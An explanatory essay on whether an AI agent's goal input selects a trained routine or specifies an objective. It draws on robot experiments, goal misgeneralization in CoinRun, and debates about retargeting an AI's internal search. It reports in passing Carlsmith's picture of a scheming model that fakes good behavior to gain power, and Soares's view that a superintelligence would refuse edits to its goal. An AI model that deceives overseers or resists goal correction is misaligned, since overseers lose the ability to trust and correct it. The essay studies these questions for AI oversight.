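# Does a goal input select a trained behavior or specify an objective?

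## Goal inputs and the two things they can do

Some AI agents learn only one task. Others take their goal as a separate input, so their operators can ask for different things without retraining them. An agent's *goal input* is the part of its input that is meant to specify what it should achieve. For example, a robot arm might receive the coordinates where a block should end up, and a household robot might receive the sentence "fetch the red cup".

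Changing the goal input usually changes what the agent does, but this could happen in two ways. The input may select a trained behavior, much as the dial on a washing machine starts one of its installed programs. Or it may specify an objective, which the agent then pursues by whatever means the situation calls for. The distinction matters in practice mainly because reading the input reveals what the agent will optimize only in the second case.

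### Policies, rewards and goals

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, s, and takes an action, a. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard measure of how well a policy does from a given state, which is the expected sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robots learn by imitation instead. Training pushes the policy toward the movements in recorded demonstrations, so nobody has to write a reward function.

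With either method, training covers only some situations and goals, in certain proportions. That mix is the policy's *training distribution*, and whatever the agent does outside it is extrapolation.

A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as input alongside the state s. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines it as any mapping that yields an ordinary policy for each goal. This definition does not require the policy for a goal to help reach that goal. The paper uses a separate condition, near-optimality over a set of goals, to require this.

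A goal can be a target state, such as block coordinates or a picture. *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot model that takes written instructions and images of the desired near-future scene, which a separate network generates from the instructions while the robot runs. A goal can also describe a reward. For example, a delivery robot might receive a *reward vector*, a short list of numbers that encodes a reward function, with weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for saving battery. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) also mentions a much less detailed variant, where the goal is just a level of total reward for the episode.

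The third form is the written instruction. Robots that take written instructions are often controlled by *vision-language-action models*, policies that map camera images and a sentence to movements. An instruction can name an action ("pick up the cup") or an outcome. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) gives the example of yellow objects ending up in the left bin and blue ones in the right. But the wording alone does not determine how the robot interprets the instruction. The same paper notes that the language in robot training data is much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary human language, so a sentence about outcomes may be given to a policy that has only learned to match a few dozen stock commands.

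### Where a goal gets its meaning

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). z_g is an embedding, a compact code for the goal, and R_g is an achievement function, which measures progress toward it. If the goal is to put a cup at a certain spot, z_g could be the coordinates of the spot, and R_g could return 1 whenever the cup is within a centimetre of it and 0 otherwise.

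The survey observes that the achievement function R_g and the policy both assign meaning to a goal. The function determines what counts as success, and the policy determines what the agent does when it receives the goal code z_g, but nothing guarantees that the two agree. In the training procedure that Colas and colleagues describe, the policy acts on z_g alone, and the algorithm uses R_g afterwards, when it computes rewards and updates the policy. After deployment, the agent can act without anyone running R_g, so the code means whatever the policy does with it. If training matched the policy to R_g only in familiar situations, the two may disagree in unfamiliar ones.

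### The two cases

Suppose the goal matters only because it picks out something that the agent already knows how to do. Then there is an index k(g) such that

π(a | s, g) = π_k(a | s), with k = k(g).

Each π_k is a *routine*, a way of acting that the agent learned in training. A goal input is a *selector* if it picks a routine and then has no further influence. Two goals with the same index produce the same behavior, and a goal that nobody used in training gets whichever routine its index picks. Colas and colleagues mention the simplest version, in which designers train separate policies and a "meta-policy" retrieves one of them using a code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

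For written instructions, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write the index as a lookup:

k(ℓ) = the j that minimizes d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)).

The function f turns an instruction ℓ into an internal representation, the ℓ_j are the instructions from the demonstrations, and d measures distance. The policy finds the nearest instruction from the demonstrations and repeats the movements that were paired with it. Chen and colleagues present this as an idealization and contrast it with a "grounded" policy, which locates the thing the instruction refers to in the current scene and acts on that.

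Grounding is a step toward the other case but falls short of it, since a robot could find the cup anywhere and still know only one way of bringing it. Under an *objective specification*, g fixes a utility function U_g, which gives every outcome a number, and the agent acts to raise the expected value of that number from the state it is in now. In the ideal case it chooses the action a that maximizes

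E[ U_g(outcome) | s, a ].

Real agents do not always take the best action, so *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) models an agent that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise.

Without some restriction, both definitions apply to every goal-conditioned policy. Any such policy satisfies the selector equation if each possible goal gets its own routine, so calling an input a selector is informative only if training fixed fewer routines than there are goals people might give. It is just as easy to find a utility function that fits a policy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that every input-output system can pass for goal-directed under some description, even a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. U_g therefore has to follow from the content of g. A robot that always drives to the left-hand shelf maximizes the utility of being near that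 shelf, but no one would derive that utility from the words "fetch the red cup".

In an intermediate case, the goal input only switches on a routine that itself pursues an end flexibly. The agent then has an objective, but the objective is part of the routine, and the input is still a selector.

### Fetching the red cup

For example, a household robot might learn in one kitchen, where the red cup always stands on the shelf to the left of the sink and the robot always reaches it through the hallway. When told "fetch the red cup" on an ordinary day, it drives down the hallway, takes the cup from the shelf and brings it back. It would do this whether the goal input selects a trained behavior or specifies an objective, so an onlooker can't tell from this which account is right.

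Now someone leaves the red cup on the table and puts a blue mug in its place on the shelf. If the instruction selects a trained behavior, the robot goes to the shelf and returns with the blue mug. If the instruction specifies an objective, the robot looks for the red cup and takes it from the table. A *counterfactual change* is a change to the scene or the goal after which the familiar behavior no longer succeeds.

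On another day the cup is back on its shelf, but a clothes rack blocks the hallway. A robot with a hallway routine stops at the rack or bumps into it, though it may edge around if there is room and its training data included clutter. A robot with the cup as its objective goes through the dining room or pushes the rack aside. It can do this even if no demonstration showed it, as long as it can work out that doing so will get it to the cup.

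*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) ran a test much like the moved cup example on five vision-language-action models. It moved the requested object and put another in its place, and the models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location. That result fits a selector, but it also fits a robot that ignores the instruction, so a further test left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location for the scene's original task. Others went to where the newly requested object had been in training, as a selector would. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot asked for a different fruit ignored the instruction and reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. Such a robot has no working goal input, so the distinction between selecting a behavior and specifying an objective does not apply to it.

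### Why skill does not settle the matter

Learned routines usually adjust to what happens around them. Sutton and colleagues describe units of behavior called options, which a higher-level policy can choose among. Each option has its own policy, a set of states in which it may start and a condition for stopping. Their example, open-the-door, covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open. The option is "closed-loop", meaning that it chooses each movement based on the current state, so an agent that only picks among such options will look attentive and competent.

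A greylag goose that sees an egg beside its nest hooks its beak over the egg and rolls it back, using small sideways movements to keep it from slipping away. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* recounts work by Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen in which someone removes the egg mid-roll, and the goose still completes the motion of rolling it home and tucking it under its body, even though the egg is gone.

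Chen and colleagues found a similar split in a robot model called π0.5. When they shifted the target object by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often reached for whichever one was now in the familiar position. When they combined the two changes, the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine trials. Visual feedback guided the arm's movement within the routine but did not determine which object the routine targeted.

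Psychologists who study habits met this problem long before roboticists did. According to Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, they call an action goal-directed if it changes both when its causal link to its consequences changes and when the value of those consequences changes. Animals with long training on an action keep performing it after experimenters have made the food it earns unattractive, but only while the experimenters withhold the food. Once the food arrives, even these animals quickly adjust. Correction after the fact can thus look much like foresight, and we should be equally cautious about attributing foresight to a robot that backs away after bumping into the clothes rack.

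Balleine and Dezfouli argue that the two kinds of control work together, with a goal-directed process evaluating chunks of habitual action that then run as units. Some robots have this structure by design. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) presents a system in which a planning agent decides what should happen next and can pass the physical work to π0.5. The agent is prompted to use short commands, such as "pick up the red cup", that stay close to π0.5's training data, because extra description makes the policy worse. The same words could well specify an objective for the planner and select a trained behavior in π0.5.

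In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model proposes many candidate instructions for a low-level policy, and a later algorithm processes them, because nobody knows beforehand which phrasing will produce the desired behavior. For example, the model might propose "move right to grasp the carrot" even though "grasp the carrot" would seem to be enough. The instruction is used to elicit a behavior, and its literal meaning matters less than the movement it produces.

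At the other end, *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) puts a general-purpose agent such as OpenAI's Codex directly in charge of the robot. The agent receives a task definition with a goal, constraints and completion criteria, then plans and runs programs that send targets to the robot's controller. From the outside, this looks like specifying an objective, because the task definition states the goal and leaves the means open. Experiments are needed to test whether the agent's behavior follows the stated goal in cases where the two could differ.

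### A distinction of degree

Most real agents fall between the pure cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) defines a numerical measure of how far behavior is directed at a given utility function. For goal inputs, it helps to ask about three things separately.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a policy is near-optimal only relative to some set of goals, so the same policy can meet the standard for a small set and fail it for a larger one. For example, a household robot might fetch any object in the house, wherever it stands, but respond to "keep the kitchen tidy" by fetching a sponge.

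Systems also vary in how flexibly they pursue a goal. A system with little flexibility follows a fixed path with small corrections. A more flexible one recombines skills it has, and a still more flexible one finds methods that no demonstration contained. Orseau and colleagues give a reason to doubt that explicit planning should be required. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level by going straight from board to move, without any search. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "win the game" is a very short description that predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

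The last is sensitivity to present consequences, which *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats as the mark of agency. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If the cheese is instead usually on the left and the mouse learns this, it goes left. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on its heater even if the heater cooled the room. The paper concludes that a trained policy generally fails too because it is frozen, and that the training process that produced it did the adapting.

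That verdict seems too strong for policies that take their own recent history as input. If someone waxes the hallway floor and the robot's wheels begin to slide left, a policy with frozen weights can still detect the drift in its last few moves and steer right. Agents vary a great deal in how much they can adapt this way, and this ability need not accompany the other two qualities. AlphaGo's policy network is extremely flexible about means, but it has one goal. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would still play for more.

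## Why reading a goal input reveals the objective only if it specifies one

People who oversee an AI system want to know its objective before it acts. A goal input seems to make this possible, because an overseer can read and correct an objective that is stored in one place. A *goal slot* is a goal input, or a variable inside the network, that is meant to hold the agent's whole objective where people can read and edit it.

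Reading the goal input helps only if it lets us predict what the system will do. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a rat that walks to a bar and pushes it down. If the rat really is walking to the bar, it should take N steps when it starts N steps away. If it really is pushing the bar, it should stop pawing when there is no bar. Likewise, to say that a robot is after the red cup is to predict that it will pursue the cup even in kitchens it has never seen.

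### From the slot's content to the agent's objective

To get from "the slot contains G" to "the agent will optimize G", an overseer needs four premises:

1. The slot controls behavior, so that a different content makes the agent act differently.
2. The content fixes which outcome the agent aims at, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
3. No other objective competes with it.
4. The slot keeps this role over time.

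Control is the weakest condition and the easiest to check. It requires only that some two goals g and g′ lead to different actions in some state s, so that π(a | s, g) ≠ π(a | s, g′). An overseer who confirms this learns that the two settings have different results, but not what either result is.

The premise about content is much more demanding, because it covers every state the agent might meet. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason why nobody can establish it by looking at the slot alone. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which turns each reward function into the policy p would produce for its negative. An agent with planner −p and reward −R therefore acts exactly like an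 agent with planner p and reward R. One pursues its reward competently and the other pursues the opposite reward incompetently, but nobody could tell them apart by observing their behavior. There is also an "indifferent" planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. So someone who finds R written in a slot can't infer anything about behavior without knowing what the rest of the system does with R.

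Overseers of an artificial agent have an advantage over people who study human preferences, because they can give the planner different reward functions and observe how it behaves with each. But this tests the planner only on the rewards and situations they thought to try.

The third premise can fail even when the slot's content means what it seems to mean. For example, a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reliably reached its assigned goal, but keys that opened nothing also influenced its path. A competing objective that uses the slot's goal as a means would be more worrying. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith describes a model that behaves well because it has calculated that doing so will bring it power, and that is ready to stop when the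 time comes. An overseer who read "be helpful" in such a model's slot would predict its behavior correctly for as long as that calculation held.

As for the last premise, further training can change what the weights do with the same goal code, and an agent that can modify itself might also change the code.

### What a selector leaves in the weights

A selector meets the first premise but not the second. In the equation π(a | s, g) = π_k(a | s), the goal appears only through the index k. Once k is set, everything the robot does in an unfamiliar kitchen comes from the routine π_k, which training stored in the weights. If training produced twenty routines, the input can pass at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits to the robot's behavior, even if the instruction is a page long.

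An overseer who reads "fetch the red cup" in such a robot learns which routine is about to run and that this routine has usually fetched a red cup. This is enough to predict the result under ordinary conditions. The prediction fails if someone moves the cup, and the information needed to foresee that failure is in the weights. Some of the robot models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues already fail in this way.

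Selectors can be a good design choice. A washing machine is safe partly because its dial can only select built-in cycles, and a robot in a fixed factory cell might be better with twenty well-tested routines than with an open-ended objective. But it is a mistake to treat a routine's label as a description of what the machine will try to bring about in untested conditions.

### Labels on modules that have their own ends

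A slot that switches among modules is harder to spot when each module flexibly pursues its own outcome. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could serve as such modules. One learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

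Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely tried to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Neither agent had a goal input, but suppose an engineer puts both of them behind one, with the settings "coin" and "chests". This input only selects a module, and the objectives are in the modules. An overseer may wrongly conclude that the input specifies the objective, because each module copes with levels it has never seen and so the system passes a test of whether it acts purposefully in new situations. The labels were accurate throughout training, but "right-hand end" and "keys" would describe the objectives better. Even those are guesses to some extent. Langosco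 and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "move right" over "move to the wall" as the description of what the CoinRun agent had learned.

When a fixed routine fails, it usually causes a clumsy accident, like a robot bumping into a clothes rack. A module with the wrong goal uses its skill to pursue that goal, and Langosco and colleagues point out that it can reach arbitrarily bad states this way. More skill may then make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of what each action leads to and a learned model of how much reward each state brings. If the reward model is biased, improving the model of what actions lead to makes the policy plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

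### What editing the slot achieves

Suppose the overseer changes "fetch the red cup" to "fetch the red cup without waking the baby". If the instruction specifies an objective, a robot that can predict what wakes babies will take a quieter route or wait until later. If the instruction selects a trained behavior, the nearest instruction in the training data is probably still "fetch the red cup", so the robot goes down the hallway as noisily as before.

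Changing "red cup" to "blue mug" may work very well on the same robot if someone demonstrated fetching the mug during its training. Seeing this work could easily persuade people that they can edit the robot's goals, when they can only choose among its routines.

With the two game-playing modules, changing "coin" to "chests" makes the system stop running to the right and start hoarding keys. No setting makes it seek coins, because neither module does. Fixing this requires changing the weights. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

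*Retargeting* means changing what an agent pursues by editing only its goal representation. Of the cases so far, it works only in those where the goal input specifies an objective.

### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious version of this idea concerns goal slots that nobody designed. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed that with very good tools for understanding a network's internals, researchers could "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that the network has internal concepts matching what people want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". It also assumes that training has given the network a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and works out how to reach it. Researchers would find both and set the concept as the search process's input. They would probably have to write the target in the network's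 own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and do so repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming.

Developers who train an AI on one goal may get an AI that pursues another, as happened with the coin. Writing the goal directly into the search would avoid this problem, but choosing the right goal would remain as hard as before. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Researchers have since tried to redirect much smaller systems, including networks that steer a mouse through a maze.

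Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defends the assumption about search. People plan by dealing with one constraint at each step and ignoring most of the others. Someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, then remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day. Many readers had instead pictured a program that generates complete plans at random and throws away the bad ones, which would be far too slow.

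Ignoring constraints is also a general way to produce heuristics, the rules of thumb that make search fast. If someone ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate of how far away the exit is. This estimate works for any start and end point. Wentworth argues that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, it helps a person with little free time to start with their calendar, whether they are planning a holiday or a workout.

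Wentworth argues that training would produce a search process that accepts many goals because training favors compact solutions, and one such process takes less space than many separate procedures. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for a route to Sacramento, and it can use the same process for both if that process accepts any destination.

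In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputed part of this. He argued that ordinary training pushes networks toward small weights, not short programs, and that the argument from smaller problems applies to networks that can loop, whereas transformers, the dominant design, do not loop internally. He still came away much more inclined to expect search inside trained networks.

### A search subroutine and the thing that calls it

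Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the search would contain the goal that matters. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the direction comes from whatever generated those plans. Changing the criterion for choosing among them would not change the generator.

Shah gave the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first, judging them partly by the estimated distance left to the goal. Retargeting A* requires changing both the goal and the estimate, and a powerful AI's estimates might be extremely specific to its old goal. Wentworth replied that ignoring constraints produces new estimates automatically, as in the maze.

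They had been imagining different kinds of AI. Shah distinguished an AI that *is* a search, with a single built-in goal, from an AI that *calls* a search as a subroutine. The second kind formulates useful subgoals, turns each into a search problem with suitable heuristics, runs the search and acts on the result. Shah argued that the part that formulates these problems really directs the system, and that it is unclear how retargeting the search would affect that part.

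This objection matters as much for reading a slot as for writing to one. The search subroutine's input may specify an objective perfectly, in that the subroutine will find a way to reach whatever goal it is given. But an overseer who reads that input at some moment may find "get to Sacramento" and learn nothing about why the agent is going to Seattle.

Wentworth was imagining roughly the AI that calls a search, except that much of the formulating of subgoals happens inside the search, when it calls itself on smaller problems. Retargeting would then change only the "outermost call", which starts the chain, and the inner calls could still work on whatever subproblems serve it. Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, though it remained unclear where the system's concepts would be located. Shah still expected real systems to depend much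 more on habits tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor part.

They also disagreed about whether someone with complete knowledge of an adult's brain, and the ability to edit it, could retarget that person's search. Shah expected that they couldn't. Wentworth thought they could, and pointed out that we give people new targets all the time. Within a couple of years, a colleague called Benito had been asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas, and settle neighbors' complaints at a party. Benito had done most of these things only once, so he can hardly have been choosing from a set of trained routines.

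The analogy is good evidence that a mind can take in an arbitrary goal and work out how to achieve it, but weaker evidence that reading the goal reveals what the mind as a whole is pursuing. You could predict from Benito's task list what he would do about the books, but not when he would look for another job. Wentworth conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time, and that a person whose search was wired to a single target would be quite unlike a normal human.

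Another commenter thought the main problem was speed. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it owes much of its strength to heuristics that only help it win. If it were retargeted to have as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would no longer help and its stored endgame tables would be useless. On this view, a retargeted AI might really pursue its new goal but do it badly, and lose out to unaltered AIs. How much this matters depends on how intense the competition is. It also matters less for inspection, as a further commenter observed, because researchers who could only detect the target of a search could still restart training whenever they found the wrong one.

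### Do networks have goal slots at all?

Retargeting assumes that an AI has a separate goal to edit. Carlsmith distinguishes a "goal slot" from a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes the agent's picture of the world and its ability to reason about means. In an AI with "clean" goal-directedness, these are separate parts, and changing the slot's content redirects the same engine. In a "messy" one, what looks like a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and there may be no line between the system's goals and its capabilities.

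Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere between reasoning explicitly about means and acting on local habits. They can take on a task they have never done before, but they also grab a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar. Training on varied tasks favors explicit reasoning, while training for speed in a narrow domain favors habits. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through each trade, but the same instincts could fail in cryptocurrency trading.

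An example in Carlsmith's report shows how goals and abilities can mix. Bob, who loves animals, takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred, who is equally strong and clever, enjoys the work. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals, whatever he has decided to do. If AIs are like Bob, a new goal will not smoothly redirect their old abilities, and giving an AI a different goal could mean changing its habits and patterns of attention throughout. The goal an overseer reads in the goal input would then be one of many influences on the AI's behavior.

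That may be less of a loss than it seems. Carlsmith's later essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety we get from an AI's motives will come from its refusing dangerous actions when they become available, and less from its caring about the right long-term outcome. An overseer who accepts this would spend less effort looking for one master goal and more finding out how the AI responds when it could take a dangerous action.

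Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more sceptical that training will produce a separate slot and engine, since training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They reject "goal realism", their name for the view that goals come first and explain behavior, in favor of "goal reductionism". According to reductionism, an AI learns many context-dependent heuristics, and people may then find it convenient to summarize the resulting behavior as the pursuit of a goal.

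They also argue that an explicit inner objective might have little to do with what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner that gets N surgical plans from a language model, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice suits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. One could call "minimize lawsuits" its objective, but its behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose and on the classifier's quirks. If N were enormous, the planner would find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits.

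This seems right about the hospital planner, where the slot's label describes neither the behavior nor the danger. The example does not show that all inner objectives are like this, because the planner cannot work out what would actually prevent a lawsuit. An agent that models the consequences of its plans could be far more coherent.

Reductionism implies that people inspecting an AI should look at its training data and behavior, and place little weight on an internal variable that seems to hold a goal. Belrose and Pope say that an AI which models its training data well will show whatever goals that data illustrates. They admit that the data may illustrate conflicting patterns, and that it is an open question which ones the AI will follow in unfamiliar situations. But an overseer most needs to know how the AI will behave in those situations, so reductionism makes the problem easier to study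 but doesn't solve it. One reader made a similar point about evolution. Belrose and Pope had written that evolution only needed to produce creatures that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, and the reader replied that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

Wentworth objected to the argument from training, because evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet organisms are very modular. Wentworth added that reducing goals to internal mechanisms is as respectable as reducing them to behavior, and guessed that the overall case against goal realism was mostly true of language models and false of humans. Carlsmith replied that some goals plainly do explain behavior. For example, a person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it. The two sides may disagree less than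 they seem to, since Belrose and Pope later said they never meant to deny that goals will describe some AIs well.

Nate Soares has long held that the hardest part of making AI safe is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, so a messy network would not reassure him. He expects the first powerful AIs to be a mess of interconnected parts with no separate goal, and he expects their eventual behavior to depend on how they resolve their internal tensions as they reflect on themselves. He clarified this after some readers took him to mean nearly the opposite, that any practical AI will have a goal slot and the challenge is to put the right goal in it. In his view, building an AI with even a rough goal slot that survives this self-reflection would be a major achievement.

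Even a goal that seems simple can leave much undecided, as a comment on the clarification illustrates. An AI that sets out to make lots of water may discover that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium. After thinking about its values, it might make only heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water. Reading "water" in the goal input at the start would not have revealed which it would choose.

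Soares does expect a fully superintelligent AI to have organized at least its behavior around a particular goal, and probably to have a cleaner internal design as well. By then, he says, it will not let anyone edit the goal slot. If he is right, overseers who wait for a readable goal to emerge will get one too late to change it, so they would have to build AIs from the start with a separate goal that they can inspect.

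## Why success in training cannot separate the two, and which tests can

A robot that has fetched the red cup a thousand times in its training kitchen will very probably fetch it there again. But this record doesn't show whether "fetch the red cup" selects a routine or specifies an objective, because the robot would have made the same trips either way.

### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

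Chen and colleagues work out why this happens in robots that learn by imitation, by comparing their grounded policy with the lookup. The grounded policy acts on where the thing that the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), is in the current scene:

π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | locate(s, r(ℓ))).

The lookup policy uses only the nearest demonstrated instruction, k(ℓ):

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)).

Suppose the red cup stood on the same shelf in every demonstration. The grounded policy locates the cup and reaches for it. The lookup policy reaches for the shelf because the demonstrations always paired that movement with "fetch the red cup". Imitation learning penalizes a policy for deviating from the demonstrated movements, so it penalizes both policies equally.

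This requires the instruction to identify the task, which Chen and colleagues write as H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0. The conditional entropy H(T | ℓ) measures how much uncertainty about the task T remains after reading the instruction ℓ. Any carefully labelled set of demonstrations meets this condition, which is harmless by itself. It becomes a problem when the demonstrations within each task also follow nearly the same path, because the instruction then predicts the movement as well as the task.

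The robot models they studied, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, both learn by a method called flow matching. The network starts from random noise a₀ and gradually turns it into a movement a. At time t, between 0 and 1, it has the mixture

a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a,

and it learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement, a − a₀. Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction. The best possible prediction under squared error is always the average of the target given everything the network can see, which here is

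v* = E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ ].

If k(ℓ) nearly determines the demonstrated movement, then seeing the scene adds almost nothing to the prediction:

E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, s, ℓ ] ≈ E[ a − a₀ | a_t, t, k(ℓ) ].

A network that uses only the key can therefore get close to the lowest achievable loss. In practice, the cup will have stood a few centimetres to one side in some demonstrations, so the network can reduce its loss by using its camera for small corrections, but not by learning to find the cup anywhere else.

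More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two, and neither can a good score on new trials in the same kitchen. Training has to include the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. The robot must also be able to see which scene it is in, or it can't choose the right movement.

The derivation shows only that training permits a lookup. A network might still ground its instructions, perhaps because it learned from other data to find named objects. To find out which policy it has learned, someone has to test it in a situation where the two would act differently.

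### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Many tests of robustness do not do this. Chen and colleagues sort changes with two indicators. Let a*(s, ℓ) be the action that the task requires in scene s under instruction ℓ. When a tester changes the scene to s′, the instruction to ℓ′, or both,

Δk = 1 if k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ), and 0 otherwise;

Δa = 1 if a*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a*(s, ℓ), and 0 otherwise.

Δk is 1 if a lookup policy would select a different routine, and Δa is 1 if success requires a different action. If someone says "get me the red cup" instead of "fetch the red cup", or repaints the shelf, both are usually 0. The old movement still works, so a robot can pass hundreds of such tests by lookup alone.

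If someone swaps the red cup with the blue mug but keeps the instruction the same, then Δk = 0 and Δa = 1, and the lookup policy repeats its old movement, which is now wrong. If someone asks for a different object, Δa is again 1, but Δk could be 0 or 1. The robot may carry on with its original task or switch to another familiar one, so a switch doesn't show that it understood the request. Chen and colleagues saw both kinds of error in real robot models. A lookup could also fail when the instruction is only reworded, if the new wording is closer to a different training instruction.

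Averaging the results of these tests into one robustness score would hide the difference. A robot that passed every test with Δa = 0 and failed every test with Δa = 1 would score 80% if four fifths of the tests changed only the wording or the paint.

### Why it is not enough that behavior changes with the goal

If changing the goal input changes what the robot does, the input controls behavior. But this doesn't show that the input specifies an objective, because the robot would also act differently if the input only selected a trained behavior. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines retargetability, a property that shows how little such a change can involve.

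Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Call the first outcome A and the other two together B. A decision procedure f takes a parameter θ and gives the probability of ending up in A or in B. It is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the parameter turns every setting that favors A into one that favors B:

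if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

An agent that maximizes utility has this property. Its parameter could be a list of how much each outcome is worth, such as 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. The agent then goes to the ghost. If we swap the first two numbers, it goes to the cherry.

Turner and Tadepalli describe a function that reads a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks fruit A if the number is 1 and fruit B otherwise. The function is retargetable because a map φ that swaps 1 and 2 turns the only setting that favors A into one that gives B. Swapping 1 with 3, 4, 5 or 6 works just as well. Yet the number only selects which fruit the function picks. Nothing about the number 4 refers to fruit, and the function cannot work out how to reach any.

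Even a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3 qualifies. It never favors A, so φ has no setting to fix. A procedure that always picks A does not qualify.

Turner and Tadepalli chose this breadth deliberately, because they want to show that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open under most parameter settings. Their proof holds even if the parameter has no meaning. A system can be "retargetable" in their sense even if people can't give it a new objective.

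The same caution applies to a robot that learned to fetch both the red cup and the blue mug. If we switch from one request to the other in the training kitchen, Δk = 1 and Δa = 1, and both hypotheses predict that the robot will succeed.

### How much one trial can tell

We can put numbers on this with Bayes' rule. After a trial, the odds of an objective specification over a selector are

new odds = old odds × P(result | objective specification) / P(result | selector).

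Suppose both hypotheses predict 95% success in familiar layouts. Each success then multiplies the odds between them by 0.95/0.95 = 1, and each failure by 0.05/0.05 = 1, so even a thousand trials would leave the odds unchanged.

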